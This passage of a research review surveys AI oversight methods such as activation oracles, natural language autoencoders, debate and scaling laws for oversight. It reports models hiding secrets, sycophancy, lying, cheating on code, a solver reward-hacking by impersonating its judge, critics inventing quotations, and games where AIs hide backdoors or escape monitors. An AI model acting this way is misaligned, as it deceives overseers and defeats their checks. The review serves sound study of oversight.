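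Steinhardt expects such assistants to improve because developers can scale them up by recording more activations and training on them for longer. He links this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that exploit more computation have tended to beat methods built on human insight. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) extended the plan to a model that is trained on a large collection of experiments on one AI system, then rewarded for solving oversight tasks with verified answers.

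The argument depends heavily on the task. If an assistant can do the task without learning about the network's internals, more data will make it better at the task but not at interpretability. Much of the research published in 2026 was about whether this had happened.

### How the methods work

To make an activation oracle, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model under study. They recorded the original model's activations from a layer a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and put one placeholder in the oracle's prompt for each token they had recorded. At each placeholder, in an early layer, they changed the oracle's own activations:

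h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's list of activations at that position, v is the recorded list, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths as vectors. The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it, so the oracle receives large and small activations at the same strength.

The oracle then writes an answer, and training makes the correct answer more likely. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Roughly 600,000 of them asked for the 1 to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones, and the rest were questions about hidden instructions and yes-or-no classification tasks. Training the oracle for a model with eight billion parameters took only ten hours on a single H100 chip.

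Transluce's predictive concept decoder, also from 2025, has two parts. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. Transluce first trains the system on web text to predict the model's output from its activations, then trains it to answer users' questions. Unlike with an activation oracle, the user can inspect the concepts behind an answer. The encoder resembles an SAE, but it learns concepts that help predict what the model will do rather than concepts that help reconstruct its activations.

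Natural language autoencoders, developed at Anthropic, don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models, both made from the model under study. The first writes a description, z, of a set of activations, h. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average squared error:

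error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the second model's reconstruction. The second model learns by ordinary regression. The first model writes several descriptions of the same activations, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries of the original texts, and later penalised the first model for drifting too far from that style. After this first stage, the two models together accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%, and the figure grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The user gets a few short paragraphs about what the activations seem to represent.

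### Activation oracles on four auditing tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could uncover hidden information about models in four tasks. In the first, a model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. In the second, a model had learned to assume the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. In the third, a model followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The fourth used models trained to give bad advice about money, extreme sports or medicine, and an investigator had to work out what the training had changed.

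On the first three tasks, the oracle beat every earlier white-box method. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those methods, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On the fourth task, it tied with a white-box method that needed separate tuning for each task. Both scored 2 out of 5, meaning the investigator found the subject of the bad advice but did not discover that the model was misaligned.

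Black-box methods came closer to matching the oracle. It outperformed the best of them on two of the three secret-keeping tasks and was slightly ahead on the fourth task. On the remaining secret-keeping task, it lost to a simple trick in which researchers made the model write the user's next message, starting with words such as "The secret is".

These results are the best evidence that oracles can read something other than text. The secret word never appeared in the conversation, so an oracle could not have found it by reconstructing what the model had read. However, researchers had trained the secrets into the models, and such narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in activations. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training to make the traces fainter, but they acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in more complicated ways. They also found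 that simple prompting was good at detecting when a model invents facts, a common problem in ordinary use.

### More data, and more kinds of data

To test the claim about scaling, Karvonen and colleagues added one kind of training task at a time. The full mixture did best in ten of the 12 combinations of model and test they tracked, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

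Each new kind of task also added examples, so the researchers compared two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each. The one trained with 60% of its examples on predicting nearby text did better on most tests than the one trained only on the other two kinds of task. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so variety and quantity both helped.

This supports Anthropic's statement that oracles improve with more, and more varied, data, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. The two quantities differ by a factor of only 2.5, whereas Wu and Wei's slopes for linear probes stabilized over roughly a tenfold range. Researchers also can't simply double the number of kinds of training task.

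The size of the gains also depended on the model and the task. In one test, researchers trained models on facts about fictional people, then tested whether oracles could recover them from activations recorded while the model read only a person's name. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but every training mixture did about equally well. On the secret-keeping tasks, an oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions was already within the margin of error of the best white-box baselines.

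### Vague answers, invented details and text inversion

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the published oracles on models that had not been given secrets. Most of the experiments used the oracles on Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, as it worked through math, logic and physics problems.

A language model judge classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. For example, when asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could apply to almost any arithmetic problem. More specific answers were often wrong. When the model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer described it as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned eggs laid by two hens.

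An oracle also gives no reliable sign of when it is guessing. Its training never rewarded it for expressing uncertainty, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles' verbal confidence barely predicts whether they are right.

Even correct answers are hard to interpret because of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text near the recorded activations and answers from that. Suppose a model writes about modular arithmetic and then hesitates, and the oracle's answer is that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected the model's uncertainty, or it may have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" and made a sensible guess. In the second case, a language model given only the text would do just as well. Text inversion can affect any method that uses activations, but oracles are especially prone to it because most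 of their training examples reward reconstructing nearby text.

Jakkli and colleagues designed a test in which text inversion couldn't help. They wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a fact. For instance, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. They had the model process identical neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", while working on each version. They gave the oracle only the activations for those phrases and tested whether it could determine if information was missing.

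It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. This may be because the activations at those few words didn't contain the answer. A linear probe trained to tell the two situations apart would help show whether they did.

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Some Chinese models give false answers on politically sensitive subjects, and the researchers tested whether an oracle could recover the truth from those models' activations. The oracle recovered it, but an oracle that received no activations did as well or better. The oracle was a version of a Chinese model and already knew the censored facts.

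The oracle did succeed on some tests. When the researchers nudged a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the nudge before the text visibly changed. On a set of just 15 questions, it also picked the right reason for a change of approach from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the same few words. Jakkli and colleagues lowered their opinion of current oracles but stayed optimistic about the general approach, because they blamed the training data more than the idea.

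### AObench and the improved oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested that diagnosis by changing the training, mainly with a new set of questions. A language model split a chain of thought written by the target model into two parts. It then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be possible to answer from the target model's activations on it. These questions were meant to make text inversion useless during training.

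The team also took activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained on text the target model had written, and added the recorded activations at twice the usual strength. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 tests, including Taboo words, sycophancy and predicting whether a model is about to backtrack. One test feeds activations for identical words in different contexts to the oracle and checks whether its answers differ as they should.

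Together, the changes raised the average AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, more than any other single change. The answers also became more specific. Bauer and colleagues still call the capability gain marginal, and think the main benefit is that the oracles are less frustrating to use.

The researchers also filtered out guesses by asking each question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% of the answers that passed the filter, but only 19.4% of cases passed.

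Some of the earlier bad results came from poor scoring. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. This can happen if, for example, an oracle gives "yes" a probability of about 10% when an answer is sycophantic and about 2% when it isn't. It will say "no" every time and be right in about half the cases in a balanced test, although its probabilities separate the two groups well. An operator could use those probabilities by lowering the threshold for raising an alarm, but would need some labelled examples to choose the threshold, and could train a linear probe on the same examples.

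This doesn't fully explain the earlier failure on sycophancy, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC and got only about 0.55 to 0.60. They used a larger target model and just 20 prompts, too few for a precise estimate. Their linear probe's 0.77 is no more reliable, since they tested it on its own training data. An AUROC of 0.83 also shows only that the oracle had useful information, not whether that information came from the model's internal state or from reconstructed text.

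### Matching probes and fitting surface patterns

Bauer and colleagues trained oracles narrowly on detection tasks that engineers would otherwise handle with a linear probe. The oracles consistently matched the probes but never significantly outperformed them. An oracle takes far more compute to run than a probe, so for a single property that someone has already labelled, equal performance is a reason to use the probe. The reason to use an oracle is then to answer questions that nobody has prepared a probe for.

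Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles' performance on predicting nearby text followed a very strong scaling law, but most of the improvement on their evaluations came in the first 10% of training. They warn that an oracle may get better at predicting nearby text by fitting superficial patterns, with no benefit to the tasks people care about. Plotting only prediction performance could therefore overstate how fast oracles are improving at those tasks.

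The most worrying and least certain result comes from early in the project, when the team trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. This model performed about as well as the oracle. The researchers mention the result only in a footnote and say they are too unsure of it to offer it as strong evidence. If it held on every task, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular set of activations contains, or for examining models that differ from the oracle. But they would be no better as monitors than a trained model that reads the transcript.

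Some evidence points the other way. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from one token and 2.10 with activations from 50. It matched Qwen3-8B, which read the full text, with activations from about 20 tokens, and scored higher with 50. However, this version of Qwen had not been specially trained for such questions, so it was a weaker baseline than the text-only model in the footnote.

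More varied training may also create new problems. Bauer and colleagues suggest training oracles on activations from models that already have special behaviours. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes doing this with Taboo models and reports blind spots for particular concepts.

### Better reconstruction without fewer false claims

Training natural language autoencoders improves reconstruction, but here too the quality of the result improves only in some respects. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative on five tests with known answers for all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, though some of the gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The proportion of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and the writing got worse.

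False claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For example, a description of activations from a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentioned. So the researchers trust general themes more than details, and they trust a claim more if it recurs in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They note that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore show that an autoencoder is improving, but not that it is better than reading the text.

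Their case studies are more persuasive. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data, and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

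In another experiment, the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then followed the user's request much more often than after a random change of the same kind. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the model's behaviour, although the rule was also stated in the prompt.

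Autoencoders also helped with the auditing game that Marks and others introduced, where semantic search of the training data had been a good baseline. An investigator with an autoencoder did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing that data, which answers part of the earlier criticism.

Another way to deal with false claims is to produce something people can check. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write passages that strongly activate a given pattern in the target model. Anyone can run a passage through the target model and measure how strongly it activates the pattern, though a person still has to decide what the pattern means. On Qwen3.6-27B, these passages reproduced unseen activations better than a natural language autoencoder did, and they were about as good for identifying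 the concept behind a steering direction.

### Training a model to report on itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) describes adding a new role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and assistant. The observer answers questions such as whether the assistant ran the code it claims to have run. It uses the same weights as the assistant and can draw on all the computation behind the assistant's answers, without transferring activations to a separate model.

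One kind of training question showed the observer a user's message and asked it to predict something about the assistant's reply. The researchers found the right answer by sampling several real replies. For the other kind, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction. Throughout, the researchers trained the assistant to keep behaving as it had before.

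They compared methods on five kinds of misbehaviour that the observer had not been trained to detect, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Larger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

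The activation oracle did worse than a model that only read the transcript, and the observer did better than both. The oracle came from Transluce and was trained to predict behaviour as well as to reconstruct text, so it differed from the 2025 design.

The researchers also trained two larger outside models on the same examples as the observer. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so the training data alone can't explain the observer's success. But the outside model in the table scored 0.828 without this training, which makes it a stronger text-only control and a fairer comparison with the observer's 0.907.

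The observer's lead also disappeared when the methods reasoned before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the outside model 0.822. The researchers suspect that much of the observer's drop came from having to state a probability in words. The study covers one model, and its test of cheating has only 40 cases. It doesn't compare the observer with chain-of-thought monitoring, since the assistant answered without written reasoning. It is also unclear whether the observer reads internal states or has just become good at predicting how a model like itself behaves.

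The observer's AUROC on the unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour did, however, rise smoothly as the researchers added training examples. Unlike the scaling law for predicting nearby text, this trend concerns a task that an overseer would want done.

### What a trend has to measure

Anyone who claims that a method for reading activations improves with scale should plot its success on a useful task alongside that of a control that receives the text but no activations. Suppose an oracle answers 40 of 100 audit questions correctly after 100,000 training examples and 60 after a million. A copy of the same model, trained on the same questions with text in place of activations, answers 38 correctly and then 60. The oracle has improved by half, but the activations added two correct answers at first and none later. If the copy had stayed at 38, the activations would account for the whole improvement.

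The control must see everything the target model had read up to that point, because activations can carry information from much earlier in a text. Jakkli and colleagues asked a language model why the target was about to change its mind. The language model was right in none of 181 cases when it saw only the words at which they had recorded the activations, but in 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. Withholding the prompt from the control could therefore make an oracle look impressive.

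A control that only reads the text will fail to find a secret that never appears there, such as a Taboo word, however good the control is. Researchers should then compare the oracle with the best black-box questioning, as in the original auditing tasks. They can also test the oracle on identical words in different contexts, as in AObench, and plot how often its answer changes correctly as its training data grows. A lower training loss would not improve the test results of an oracle that relies on reconstructing those words.

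## Debate and other oversight methods against simpler supervision

Like an activation oracle, debate needs a control, because a judge who picks the right answer after a debate might have picked it anyway. Researchers have used several controls since 2018, and debate's measured benefit has depended heavily on which one they chose.

### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. After training, the developer can use the systems' answers without holding more debates.

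Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last disputed point, rather than compare everything about the two places. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

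A mathematical example shows how much debate could help a limited judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again points to a wrong part. After 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

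In a debate between perfect players, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real systems don't play perfectly.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debating programs chose them.

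### The baselines for debate

Researchers compare debate with a judge who answers alone and with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. Researchers often assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters have material that the judge lacks, such as a long document, a third baseline is to let the judge read that material.

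Consultancy can be very easy to beat. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI judge that believed the adviser about 90% of the time. If a judge is that trusting whether the adviser is right or wrong, and the adviser is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. If the adviser instead argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct, and is right 84% of the time, the same judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or about 77%. Debate then has to beat 77% instead of 50%, even though the judge is no better.

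### Missing information and missing ability

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories from the QuALITY reading test. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a story and argued for different answers. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only their arguments, with quotations that a program had checked against the text.

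| What the judge had | AI judge, % right | Human judges, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The full story | 92.5 | about 89, from an earlier study |

Debate was much better than the first two baselines, though the AI judge was still far less accurate with debate than when it read the story. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. This made the judge more accurate, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent. In consultancy, however, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. The debate result was encouraging because training by debate would make systems more persuasive.

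The judge in this experiment lacked information, whereas people overseeing very capable AI systems may be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three had an article hidden from the judge, five were text questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic with nothing hidden, and one included images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

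Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge working alone, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. Letting the judge read the article worked better still. On text tasks where nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate than alone. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger system to learn from.

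A debater can quote a fact the judge lacks, but it is harder to teach the judge to recognise a bad proof. Stronger debaters still raised the judge's accuracy in this study, mainly on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, but the gain was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser or one debater argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges found right and wrong answers about equally convincing. In debate, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected some additional right ones. Training a model on verdicts from debate would therefore be less likely to reinforce its existing mistakes, even where the judges were no more accurate overall.

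### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to explain the mixed results using programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. The baseline had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it judged wrong.

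The study tested five pairs of critic and judge. Its score averages how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and had no effect on the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it.

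Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability may explain the difference. The critic's advantage over its judge is still a useful explanation, because a laboratory can measure it beforehand. Later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Nearly all the benefit came from one critique, which takes much less work than a full debate.

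### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Roughly half started with a false general belief about the subject. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and chose again.

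Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, while it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The gain is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%, the score for guessing. It ended only nine points above the consultancy group, and with about 100 people in each condition, chance could produce that gap. However, when the researchers included a second group who read debates before discussing them, overall accuracy after reading was 61.3%, which is more clearly above chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

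AI judges benefited much less from the same debates. Without any false beliefs added to its instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models knew far more about the subjects than the people did, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. A laboratory that wants to replace human judges with cheap AI ones cannot assume that the human results will apply to them.

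### Training by debate

Irving and colleagues had proposed debate for training, but the experiments above used finished models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early test of training. The researchers trained a model to win debates about hidden QuALITY stories. They also trained the judge to give well-calibrated verdicts, which dealt with the problem of the overly trusting judge. Of the methods they tried, only debate made the judge significantly more accurate as the debater got stronger.

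The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In the baseline, a weaker model judged each solution, and its verdict was the reward. In the debate version, a second copy of the model being trained criticised the solution before the judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

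The baseline led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

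| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems, % |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6 |
| AI judge after a critique | 74.7 |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 77.3 |

Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the automatic check. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks where nobody can check the answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

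The success depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their result with another team's experiment, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

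They also weakened the judge by taking away its written reasoning. The critic then invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but had not tested them in training.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to study training that took fewer resources. For each of 28 questions, its researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic fixed this. But stronger critiques gave no measurable improvement over ordinary ones, and a rebuttal round lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

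This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind study, in which preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. One explanation is that selecting from a pool puts less pressure on the judge than training does. A solver in training can discover a trick that works on every question, whereas selection only finds the best solution already in the pool.

### Predicting oversight across a wider gap

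None of these judges had to oversee a system far beyond their own ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as that gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. Many models played each role, and the researchers gave every model a separate rating for each, using the Elo system from chess:

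chance that the Guard wins = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_H and E_G are the two players' ratings in that game. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower.

The researchers then related skill at each game to general ability, g. They took g from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Their formula has three parts:

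- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

A model below g₁ is too weak to play properly, and one above g₂ gains nothing from being cleverer, just as a perfect noughts and crosses player can't get any better at the game. Between those points, the model's rating in the game rises with its general ability at a slope of α. If α is 0.5, a model with 200 more points of general ability has a rating 100 points higher in the game. The Guard and the Houdini each have their own line, so whether oversight gets easier or harder as general ability increases depends on which line is steeper.

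Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games. In Debate, the judge was the Guard. In Mafia, a group of players had to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looked for malicious behaviour hidden in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tried to stop an AI in a simulated company from escaping. In debates on questions designed to test truthfulness, judges improved with general ability but debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, the attacker's line was steeper, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because those backdoors were harder to spot.

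A large capability gap can also be crossed in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal general ability, each rating rises one point per point of general ability, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. In a single step, the two are rated equally and the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. With two steps of 200 points, each Guard has a 76% chance of winning, and the chance that both win is 58%. With four steps of 100 points, each step is safer still, but the chance of winning all four is only 52%.

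Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each game and predicted success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames at a gap of 400 points in general ability. The rate for Debate, which Elasky and colleagues mention is the highest, is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games. Their rates fall further as the gap widens, and the rate for Debate settles at about 50%.

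The forecasts assume that the fitted lines don't level off and that success at one step doesn't depend on earlier steps. They also assume that debaters really oppose each other, although capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The researchers instructed models to deceive but did not train them to. Votes on a website are also a rough measure of general ability. The percentages are less informative than the comparison of slopes, which shows whether the overseer or the overseen system gains more from greater ability.

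### Checking the steps or checking the answer

Process supervision, like debate, is a proposed way to supervise work that is hard to check. The supervisor examines each step of a model's reasoning instead of checking only the final answer, which is the simpler baseline, called outcome supervision. Researchers have more than once changed their verdict on which works better.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared supervising each reasoning step with supervising only the final answer on school mathematics problems. The final answers were about equally accurate, and supervising only the answers needed far fewer labels. But models supervised only on answers more often reached a correct answer through a faulty step.

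A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems, a stronger model and about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They trained one network to score steps and another to score whole solutions by their final answers, then used each to choose the best of many attempts at a problem. The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the answer scorer did so for 72.4%. The earlier tie evidently depended on easy problems and little feedback, and supporters of losing methods hope for this kind of reversal.

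The simpler method returned in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes training a model mainly by rewarding correct final answers. One version's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. DeepSeek also tried scoring the steps but gave it up because steps were hard to define and judge, and because the model could exploit the scorer. An automatic check of the answer takes almost no compute and is much harder to fool than a step scorer, so developers could use it for far more training.

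The 2022 and 2023 studies did not measure this advantage. Lightman and colleagues used their scorers to choose between finished solutions, whereas DeepSeek used its reward to change the model over a long training run. A scorer with small flaws can be excellent for choosing between solutions but poor as a training reward.

The current verdict covers only final answers and doesn't establish that the reasoning is sound. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), smaller models trained only on final answers usually got those answers right, but another language model preferred their reasoning to that of models trained in other ways in only 25.5% of comparisons on one set of problems and 30.9% on another. In one case, one of these models had reached the right answer through an artificial rounding trick. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the judge was an AI model, but Uesato and colleagues had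 found the same weakness in 2022. Checking final answers also doesn't help with tasks such as open-ended research, which have no automatic check.

### What developers use in late 2026

Training on checkable answers is now an established way to improve models at mathematics and programming. Elasky and colleagues report that developers rely mainly on human experts' labels and ratings by other language models for work that a program can't check, such as creative writing. Debate would have to replace these simpler forms of supervision.

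No leading AI company is known to use debate or a similar protocol in its products or regular training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reports no known documented case. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so undisclosed use is possible. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers used related methods, in which a model plays against itself, mostly to produce training data for weaker models.

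Consultancy, by contrast, is widespread, though few people call it that. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. The adviser is right much more often than in the experiments, but the person still hears only one side. A company could add a critic to such a product without training any model by debate. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this would help mainly where the critic spots mistakes better than the user does and the user checks the critic's claims.

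## Judging a method where the baseline is expected to fail

Researchers mostly test debate on questions with known answers so that they can score it, but its supporters want it for questions on which people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Supporters of several other new methods similarly argue that the baseline wins today because current conditions suit it, and that those conditions won't hold for more capable AI systems. This argument distinguishes safety research from most machine learning. A company that sorts photographs can expect next year's photographs to look much like this year's, whereas a safety researcher may want a method for models that don't exist yet.

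### The argument in three premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The baseline works because of a condition that holds today.
2. The condition will lapse in more capable systems.
3. The new method does not depend on the condition.

If all three premises are true, today's comparisons take place in the wrong conditions, and a loss is weak evidence about which method will be better later.

This argument removes evidence against the new method but adds none in its favour, because a method that doesn't depend on the condition can still fail for another reason. It also doesn't help decide which method to use while the condition holds. And it works only if all three premises are true. Someone who thinks each has a 70% chance, independently of the others, should put the chance that all three are true at about 34%.

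Three conditions matter most for the methods discussed so far.

| Condition | Baseline that relies on it | New method offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| People can judge the output | Training on human feedback | Debate |
| The model writes out the reasoning that matters | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Activation oracles |
| Labelled examples of the bad behaviour exist | Linear probes | SAEs |

### Output that people cannot judge

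In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks describes standard machine learning as a way of turning data and judgements of behaviour into well-behaved models. It fails when the judges don't understand the behaviour they are judging. His example is a model that cheats on a programming task too subtly for reviewers to notice, even with AI assistance. If the model represents that it cheated, a method that extracts this information could catch the cheating.

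The second premise holds for open-ended research but not for competition problems, whose final answers a program can check however capable the solver is.

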